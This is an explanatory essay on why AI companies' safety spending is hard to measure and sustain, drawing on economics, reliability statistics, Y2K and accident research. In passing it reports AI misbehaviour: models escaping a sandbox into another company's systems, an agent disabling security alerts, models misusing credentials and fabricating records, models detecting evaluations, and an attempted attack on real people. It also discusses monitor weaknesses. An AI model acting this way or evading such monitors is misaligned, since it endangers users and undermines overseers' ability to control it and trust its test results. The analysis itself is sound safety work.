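# Why safety spending at AI companies is hard to sustain

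## What counts as safety spending at an AI company, and how much is there?

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of their research and engineering is capability work, which is meant to improve what the models can do. Their safety spending is the money, staff and computing power they use to reduce the harm their systems might do, along with the delays they accept for the same purpose. In this industry, computing power and delay can matter as much as money or staff.

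Safety spending is hard to sustain because its costs are much easier to see than its benefits. A company knows at once what it pays for a test, a monitoring system or a postponed launch. The harm these prevent never happens, so nobody can count it, and a careful company can look the same as a careless one until something fails. Nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have had the same problem. To judge how much it matters for AI, we need to know roughly what companies spend now and what they would spend if they bore the full cost of a failure.

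### What the money buys

Much of the work goes into testing and containing a model before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), with network barriers that cut the whole computer cluster off from the internet. The company then has its strongest models try to break out, a form of red-teaming. It holds one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

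Safety spending also includes alignment research, which tries to make models act as people intend, and interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside them. Documentation takes staff time as well. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step.

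Monitoring continues as long as a model is in use, and its cost grows with use. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. Anthropic pays for all these checks whether or not any of the blocked actions would have caused harm, which can't be determined from the number of blocks.

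Safety measures can delay a company's models, and no budget line records what that delay is worth. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned training run on hold. By November it had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledged that its new requirements slow its releases. How much a few weeks' delay matters depends on what rivals do in that time.

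Safeguards also disrupt paying customers' work. OpenAI has acknowledged that the safeguards on its Astra models can slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks. The Rundown AI explains that a ChatGPT user may get a request for review, whereas a task that a developer's software sends directly to the model stops. Each interruption loses the company a little revenue or goodwill, and presumably sends some customers elsewhere.

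Computing power taken from capability work is the kind of safety spending that outsiders can most easily miscount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and confined work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Processors assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction slowed OpenAI's progress on its best model, but the company thinks researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models. Computing power that a safety rule takes from one project is therefore not necessarily spent on safety.

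### The public figures

The most precise public number comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-led research and development, the share was about 12%.

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work. The company considers both shares conservative. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research tends to need less computing power than training very large models. This may explain part of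 the gap between the two shares, since large training runs increase the total used to calculate the 6%, but Anthropic's figures do not establish this.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on machines. Twenty good researchers studying a small model might do valuable work but add little to the 6%. The figure also covers only one week, which the company chose and measured itself. Anthropic intends to publish such figures regularly, which would at least show whether the share is changing.

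OpenAI's best-known figure is its estimate that expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model runs it monitors. We can't work out the share of the company's resources that goes to safety from this figure without knowing how much of OpenAI's computing the monitors cover, which, as The Next Web observed, the company did not say. Monitoring would add 2% to OpenAI's total computing if it covered a tenth of it, and 10% if it covered half. The figure also excludes staff time. The safety, security and research teams respond to serious alerts, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

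OpenAI had made an earlier pledge of the same percentage in 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment and promised 20% of its computing power to safety research. People with knowledge of the matter told Fortune (2024) that executives had declined the team's requests for computing power, and one said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The company dissolved the team within a year. A company's pledge is therefore poor evidence of how much it actually spends on safety.

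The main public estimate of safety staff comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, writing in Mint, commissioned the count after the laboratories declined to say how many people they had working on safety. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees.

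The method can overcount or undercount safety staff. Glass.ai included temporary fellows, people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws). But a search of public profiles will miss anyone whose profile doesn't mention safety work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low. Anthropic, for which the count was 119, replied that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that the number "materially understates" the people whose daily job is reducing risk. The objection is hard to assess because none of the three companies gave its own number. xAI did not reply.

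These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The same company could well come first on one measure and last on another. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing and excludes the computing that serves customers. The Glass.ai figure is a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. OpenAI's 20% is an overhead on whatever it chooses to monitor. Converting any of them into dollars would require salaries, the price of computing and an estimate of what delay costs.

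Reorganisations also make safety spending harder to measure. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and assigned the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and named a head of safety to whom the research leads report. Whichever account is right, a headcount by team name could change sharply after such a reorganisation even if the same people kept doing the same work, or stay constant even if they did less of it.

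The deeper difficulty is that much safety work is also capability work. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls progress on alignment and monitoring "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. It is an alignment technique, but it was also key to making the early AI assistants, so its cost could be counted under either safety or capability. Anthropic's rule for ties puts such work under capability. A company using the opposite rule could report a much larger safety share for the same work.

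Outside researchers have tried to separate safety work from capability work in a way that companies could not manipulate. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) worry that a company will relabel its projects if the labels carry consequences. They would therefore rather count some harmless work as capability work than miss some capability work. This bias suits their aim of limiting capability work, but their method would tend to understate safety spending.

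In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose an accounting method to go with such a definition. Each company would log all the computing power it uses, record the purpose of each job, and publish the totals by category. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but think additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, the error would be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported for its research.

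### How much a company would choose to spend

Even a perfect figure would not tell us whether it was too low. For that we need some idea of the right amount, and the standard economic calculation is short. Suppose a company spends s on safety in a year. Let p(s) be the probability of a disaster in that year, which falls as s rises, and let L be the loss the company would bear if the disaster came. The probability of a harm multiplied by its size is the expected loss, here p(s)L. A company that cares only about money will pick s so as to minimise

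s + p(s)L

The company keeps spending on safety until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar.

To see what this implies, take an invented curve, p(s) = 0.10 × exp(−0.01s), with s and L in millions of dollars. With no spending the chance of disaster is 10% a year, and every further $69 million or so halves it. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives s = 100 × ln(0.001L). If the company stands to lose $10 billion, L is 10,000 and s comes to about 230. The company spends $230 million a year and leaves a 1% risk. (If it stood to lose $1 billion or less, it would spend nothing at all.)

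The best level of spending depends on whose losses L includes. The company's private loss is the part of the harm it bears, such as lost sales, legal costs and damage to its reputation. The social loss is the total harm to everyone, including the company. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion in all, with nine tenths of it borne by other people. If L is the social loss, 100,000, the best spending is about $460 million a year and the remaining risk is 0.1%. Moving from the first level to the second costs an extra $230 million a year and cuts the expected social loss by $900 million. The company gets only $90 million of that saving, so it would be $140 million worse off each year.

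This is the market-failure argument that AI companies underspend on safety. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The argument holds even if managers aren't reckless and judge the odds correctly. In the example, the managers know the exact risk and respond to it sensibly, but still leave it ten times higher than it should be.

The overlap between safety and capability improves the result slightly. If half of every safety dollar came back to the company through a better product, then by the same calculation it would spend about $300 million and leave a risk of 0.5%. That is still well short of $460 million, and the incentive would favour safety work that customers notice.

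In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones does the calculation for an enormous L, the case in which AI kills a large part of humanity, either because someone misuses it or because the system escapes control. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most scenarios in his fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if one places no value on future generations. In the United States, where GDP is about $30 trillion, 1% is about $300 billion a year.

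Jones supports the intuition with the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His estimate is of what a whole society should spend, from whatever source, so it sets no target for any one company's budget. It does show how much smaller a company's loss can be than society's, because no company could pay for a disaster on that scale and its own L is capped at roughly what the company is worth.

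The 1% figure is uncertain, and Jones himself does not claim that any exact number is right, according to Gilson's (2026) account for Stanford's business school. The value of a life is a more certain part of the calculation than p(s), the amount by which a further dollar reduces the risk. The example above assumes a curve for p(s), but a real company has to estimate one, largely from years in which the disaster did not happen.

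## How much does a record without accidents prove?

When serious failures are rare, a period in which nobody has seen one is weak evidence of safety, because a careless company will usually have a clean record too, at least for a while.

Suppose that a careful company has a 1% chance of disaster each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. An outsider can't tell which kind a particular company is, and at first thinks the two equally likely. Then ten quiet years go by. A careful company gets through ten years without a disaster about 90% of the time (0.99^10), and a careless one about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, turns these figures into the chance that this company is careful:

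P(careful | quiet) = P(quiet | careful) × P(careful) / [P(quiet | careful) × P(careful) + P(quiet | careless) × P(careless)]

= (0.904 × 0.5) / (0.904 × 0.5 + 0.599 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60

After a decade without a disaster, the outsider's confidence that the company is careful has risen from 50% to 60%. Each further year without one multiplies the odds that the company is careful by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. At that rate, it takes about 71 years in total to reach 95% confidence.

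An outsider would learn far more from a disaster than from a quiet year. If one happened in the first year, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the company was careless would rise to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01), or 83%, and it would take about 39 quiet years to bring that estimate back to 50%. Even a disaster can mislead, since about one in ten careful companies will have one within a decade.

A gap between 1% and 5% is also easier to detect than the gap in the earlier spending example, where a company that considered only its own losses left a 1% risk and one that spent the best amount for society left 0.1%. Ten years without an accident would raise the chance that a company was the more careful one from 50% to 52%, and reaching 95% would take about 325 years. The extra $230 million a year that the more careful company spends would make almost no difference to the record that outsiders see.

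The statistical "rule of three" puts an upper bound on a failure rate without requiring a guess in advance about what careful and careless companies are like. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, and setting that equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small. A company would need about 300 years without an accident to show in this way that its yearly risk was below 1%.

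### Cars, aircraft and AI models

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Even if the self-driving cars never killed anyone, they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode between 2009 and 2015.

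A realistic test takes longer, because even good cars will have some fatal crashes. The same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, over roughly 500 years, to show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Safety gets harder to measure as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same difficulty in software. Civil aircraft systems often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run perfectly for 1,000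 hours therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it would first have to run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers know something about a program before they run it, but show that this doesn't help much. If the target is far beyond what anyone can test, an observer must be nearly convinced that the program meets it before the test starts. They also considered a developer whose earlier products had all met the target. For an observer who starts from ignorance, the chance that the next product will meet it after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five. Even that figure assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software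 are.

This problem is severe for AI companies because they replace their models within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5.2, two versions later. If we put four months without an accident into the first calculation, the chance that the company is careful rises from 50% to 50.3%, and then the company releases a new model with no record of its own. Anthropic's share prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni's report for Reuters.

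An older model's record without accidents is weaker evidence of a new model's safety if the new model can do more. A model that can't break into a hospital's computers will never do so, but its clean record is no evidence of how a successor with that ability will behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

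AI companies can build up a long record faster than aircraft makers can, because their models do an enormous amount of work in a short time. If agents made a billion decisions in a month without a serious failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about three per billion decisions. But at the same pace, that bound still allows about three serious failures in the following month. The rule also assumes the trials are independent, but thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws. A flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances could stay hidden through a billion ordinary decisions and then affect many copies at once.

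### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 repairs

When precautions prevent harm, people often conclude that the danger was small and the precautions unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox. Harm is absent both when precautions work against a real danger and when the alarm was false, so by Bayes' rule its absence can't help anyone decide between the two. People who call the precautions a waste because nothing happened are therefore mistaken, as are those who paid for them and cite the same record as proof that they worked. To settle the matter, we need to find someone who faced the same danger and did not prepare.

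The Year 2000 computer problem comes unusually close to such a comparison. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, in The Conversation, estimates that companies and governments spent about $300 billion on repairs, and other estimates go as high as $500 billion. The date then arrived in every country at almost the same time. Some countries had done much less than others to prepare, but very little went wrong anywhere. Ticket machines jammed on some Australian buses, and a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900.

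The Los Angeles Times (2000) wrote on New Year's Day that the repair effort was perhaps the biggest reason for the calm. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* argued that organisations had fixed most of the faults in advance, and that some of the remaining failures, such as satellites that went out of action for hours, would have been big news in any other week. Surveys from before the date change are also good evidence that the bug was real. More than 70% of companies said in them that they had already had Year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had noticed.

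Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money was nevertheless wasted. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, less than eleven months before the deadline, and Italian organisations repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. The American and Australian governments planned to evacuate most embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet the countries that did little had no more trouble than those that had spent heavily, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited for things to break and then fixed them, except in a few systems that had to run without interruption. On this view, the 70% figure supports the cheaper policy, because it shows that companies fixed faults as they appeared without much inconvenience.

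Defenders of the repairs have two main replies. The first is that countries which did little had less to lose. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe relied less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin grants this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. The second is that countries which spent little benefited from work done elsewhere. An article in Down To Earth objects that the sceptics overlook the software patches for the bug. Quiggin answers that a shared patch would not have helped much if engineers needed to check vast numbers of devices one by one, as in the official account. And if other countries' work was enough, Australia could have relied on it too.

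I find Quiggin's case most convincing for small businesses and routine equipment, where the comparison is good. It is much weaker for banks, power grids and other critical systems. Italy did repair some of those, so no heavily computerised country left them alone, and we can't observe what would have happened in one that did. The evidence suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that all of it was.

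The dispute also shows that an invisible benefit can encourage overspending. Quiggin notes that officials who recommended repairing everything ran little risk, because they could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while those who recommended waiting could expect the blame for any failure. A fixed and famous deadline, which AI risk lacks, probably made that fear of blame much stronger. Once the date had passed, organisations ended programmes they had planned to run for years.

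### Near misses

One way to deal with the rarity of disasters is to count smaller events, such as near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. In most industries, near misses are much more common than disasters. Counting more common events could greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no worse than human drivers', but only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show the same for injuries. Their hypothetical fleet would need 12.5 years for the first test and two months for the second.

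The same applies to our two companies. Suppose the careful one has a 10% chance of a near miss in any year and the careless one a 50% chance. Five years without a near miss would raise the chance that a company is careful to about 95%, whereas five years without a disaster would raise it only to 55%. This works only if both companies report every near miss. If the careless company hid nine out of ten, its reported rate would be about half the careful company's, and it would look safer.

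People also tend to misread near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards, even when they know the statistical risk. In one of their experiments, all the participants saw data about failures, but only some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it were more willing to take the risk. The effect may extend beyond the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s in which people who had escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse.

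Feeling safer after surviving a danger is sometimes reasonable. If a levee holds against a record flood, that is some evidence that it is strong. The experiments concern cases where the good outcome depended partly on luck, so the next similar event could easily end differently.

How people describe a near miss seems to affect how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about a house in the path of a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that didn't happen became complacent, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

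AI companies have begun to disclose events of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released its first six reports, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In one case OpenAI has disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and disabled them. A reader could see this as a harmless misunderstanding or as a period when an attack might have gone unnoticed. The experiments suggest that many people would see it as harmless.

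### Counting what the monitors stop

Blocked actions are the most direct sign of prevention that an AI company can publish. Anthropic's roughly 21,000 blocks in August 2026, or one in 47,000 agent decisions by Mint's account, at least show that its monitor is doing something. It is much harder to say how much safety they represent, because the total combines several quantities:

blocked actions = harmful attempts × share that the monitor catches + false alarms

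Suppose half of the 21,000 blocks were false alarms, so the monitor caught 10,500 harmful attempts. If it catches 99% of such attempts, about 100 got through. If it catches 80%, about 2,600 did. The number of blocks is the same in both cases, although the company has a much bigger problem in the second.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The count will fall if the models behave better, but also if they get better at avoiding the monitor or if engineers loosen its rules. The rate of one in 47,000 also depends on what counts as a decision, so it will drop if agents start splitting their work into smaller steps, even if their behaviour is otherwise the same. Comparing companies is harder still because, as Business Today noted, there are no standard methods for such measurements.

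A company can estimate what share of bad actions its monitor catches by testing it on known examples. AISI did this with a monitor that looked for models cheating in its tests, using examples that staff had found by hand. AISI still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds, because it might have missed some cases. The estimate also needs regular updating. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in recent models.

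Even a perfect monitor could not show what the agents would have done if nobody had stopped them. OpenAI concedes that blocking actions limits what it can learn about this. A company needs a comparison group to find out, as in the Year 2000 dispute, but it can hardly switch off its safeguards on real systems and wait for damage. OpenAI partly solves this problem by replaying real work in simulation. It removes identifying details from past conversations and has different models continue from the same point. For agents' tasks, it uses another model to imitate the responses of outside software. A company could presumably replay blocked actions in the same way and count how many would have caused harm.

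### When models recognise a test

Tests also let a company find faults without waiting for a disaster, because it can set up dangerous situations on purpose. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and the agents adjust each attempt based on the last one. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records for lost data without telling the user. Years of operation without an accident might not have revealed these faults.

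A passed test is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. In one set of evaluations, two of Anthropic's models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. The problem has grown since then. In 96% of runs in a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

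Clean test results could be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise tests. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model never misbehaves, and an unsafe one misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. If the unsafe model recognises no tests, Bayes' rule gives a 99.9% chance that the model is safe after ten clean tests. If it recognises 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance is only 55%.

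That is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use, and found that models which often reasoned about being tested respected them *more* often in real use. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in practice, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing them. Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an attempted attack on real people during an AISI test and found that the model often reasoned, wrongly, that its targets were simulated.

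To correct for a model's recognition of tests, outsiders would need to know how much it changes the model's behaviour and in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of either. Anthropic did report that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But that awareness could have made the choices safer or more dangerous.

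Comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI did, is probably the best way to find out. This works for common faults, such as ignoring a warning, because they happen often enough in real use for a company to measure the difference, but disasters are too rare.

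## Why do safety budgets shrink inside companies that mean well?

Managers know more about their company than outsiders do, but like outsiders, they rarely see the disasters that its safety spending prevents. They do see what it costs every month. A company's safety work can therefore shrink without anyone deciding that it should.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001) explained this in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, using a model of a factory or office under pressure. They had spent a decade studying why improvement programmes fail in industries from semiconductors to oil. The title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

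In the model, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, which is how much good output each hour yields. Capability declines as machines age and procedures go out of date, and only time spent on maintenance, training and improvement restores it. A manager who moves an hour from maintenance to production raises output at once, while capability takes months to decline. When output later falls, the obvious response is to take more hours from maintenance, which makes the next fall worse. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

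Some invented numbers show the timing. A worker has 40 hours a week, of which 32 go to production and 8 to maintenance. Capability starts at one unit an hour and loses 5% of its value each month, which the 8 hours of maintenance exactly make up. Output is

production hours × capability = 32 × 1 = 32 units a week

The manager then halves maintenance to 4 hours. Output immediately rises 12.5%, to 36. But capability starts falling towards 0.5, and after t months it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^t. Output drops below its old level after five months and reaches 27.7 after a year. By then the worker has produced less in total than if maintenance had stayed at 8 hours. Restoring the 8 hours at that point would cut output further, to 24.6, and it would take about eleven months to return to 27.7, so a manager who judged the change by its first six months would think it had failed.

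Managers also misread the early gain. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each employee and pressures the staff. Each employee finds two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. Staff who hide their shortcuts make the mistake harder to discover. Over time the company promotes people who rescue projects in trouble, and those people then favour others like themselves.

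The problem is worse for safety work than for maintenance, because neglecting safety may not affect output at all. Using the earlier figures, suppose cuts raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%. A manager who makes the cuts and changes jobs after four years has an 81% chance of leaving before a disaster happens. Most such managers will have saved money and will wrongly conclude that the spending was unnecessary.

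Repenning and Sterman's main cases are about maintenance. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment ran 10% to 15% less of the time. In their account, chemical companies had been cutting costs since the oil crisis of 1973. Mechanics had to repair critical equipment when it broke, so managers could save money only by cutting preventive work. Breakdowns then increased and took mechanics away from the remaining preventive work.

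A team at Du Pont turned the model into a game in which employees ran an imaginary plant and saw the results of their decisions within hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993 and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Some of that gap may reflect better managers at the plants that joined early. One member of the team predicted that the company would move people elsewhere as soon as the problems declined. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme, despite estimated savings of more than $350 million a year.

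BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, took up the same programme in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, which the managers expected because they had played the game. The average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three quarters. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane, a job that took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do it for eight years but thought they didn't have time.

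The Lima refinery could recover because its neglect was costing money that people could find once they looked. *The Capability Trap* also applies the model to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minnesota, where the warning was much more sudden.

### Paying for what can be measured

Pay can draw effort away from safety even if everyone understands the trade-off. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In a simplified version, an engineer puts t₁ hours into launching products and t₂ hours into looking for hidden faults, with bonuses of a₁ and a₂ for each hour's worth of results. The engineer chooses the hours that maximise

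a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the total effort. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the engineer spends it on the one with the larger bonus. If the employer can't measure the search for faults, a₂ is zero, and any bonus for launches draws effort away from the search.

This helps explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even for work they could measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expect to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. Their other remedy is to divide the jobs, so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones.

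That is a good argument for a separate safety team whose pay does not depend on launches, but this arrangement does not protect the team's budget. The executive who sets the budget also has measurable targets, such as revenue and release dates, so the same problem occurs one level higher. The simplified version also leaves out that some people will look for faults without a bonus because they care about the result.

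### Drift towards the limit

Psychologists and engineers who study accidents have described the same imbalance without referring to pay. Reason (1990) wrote in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that all organisations divide limited resources between production and safety. The two goals are compatible in the long term, but production tends to take priority when they conflict in the short term. Money spent on production has a fairly certain result, and managers soon learn whether it worked. Feedback about safety is mostly negative, irregular and often misleading, so managers may find it compelling only after a major accident.

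Reason thought that most accidents stemmed from decisions made far from the control room. An industry analysis he cites found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest began in maintenance or in management decisions, where a budget cut would take effect.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described what happens when many people make such decisions separately. He pictured a workplace as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Management pushes people away from the first boundary, and they move away from the second by looking for easier ways to work. Both movements take the organisation towards the third.

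The warning signs are weak because hazardous systems have several layers of protection. If someone bypasses one layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so the shortcut becomes normal practice. The danger of one person's shortcut also depends on what other departments have done. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people responsible for its design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each been trying to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

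Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter the drift, but only while they lasted. He put more hope in making the limit of safe operation visible, so that people would know how close they were to it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, so the account is at least consistent, though a simulation can't show how often real organisations behave this way.

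Accident reports can't settle that either. After a disaster, investigators nearly always find earlier compromises, but nobody investigates a company that made the same compromises and had no disaster. A fair test needs data on both kinds of company.

### Injuries when money is tight

Workplace injuries are common enough to provide evidence on this question. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injuries at American companies with how closely the companies' profits matched stock analysts' forecasts. Missing a forecast can be expensive, as when eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed by one cent. A company that has met its forecast or beaten it by no more than two cents a share is therefore more likely than others to have cut spending to do so.

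Caskey and Ozel's study covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces, filed between 2002 and 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at companies that met or just beat the earnings forecast and 3.69 at the others, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at about 12% in their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

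Companies don't report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel used broader measures. Among the companies that barely made their forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending had fallen unusually far and where each employee produced more. Both patterns fit the capability trap. The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised insurance premiums more, and where companies depended on government contracts they could lose over a poor safety record, all of which gave someone in the company a reason to notice injuries before the quarter ended.

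Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and discussed safety more on their earnings calls. This suggests that attention from investors doesn't always make workplaces more dangerous. Analysts may put pressure on managers with their forecasts, but they may also ask about accidents. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether accidents are frequent enough for analysts to ask about them.

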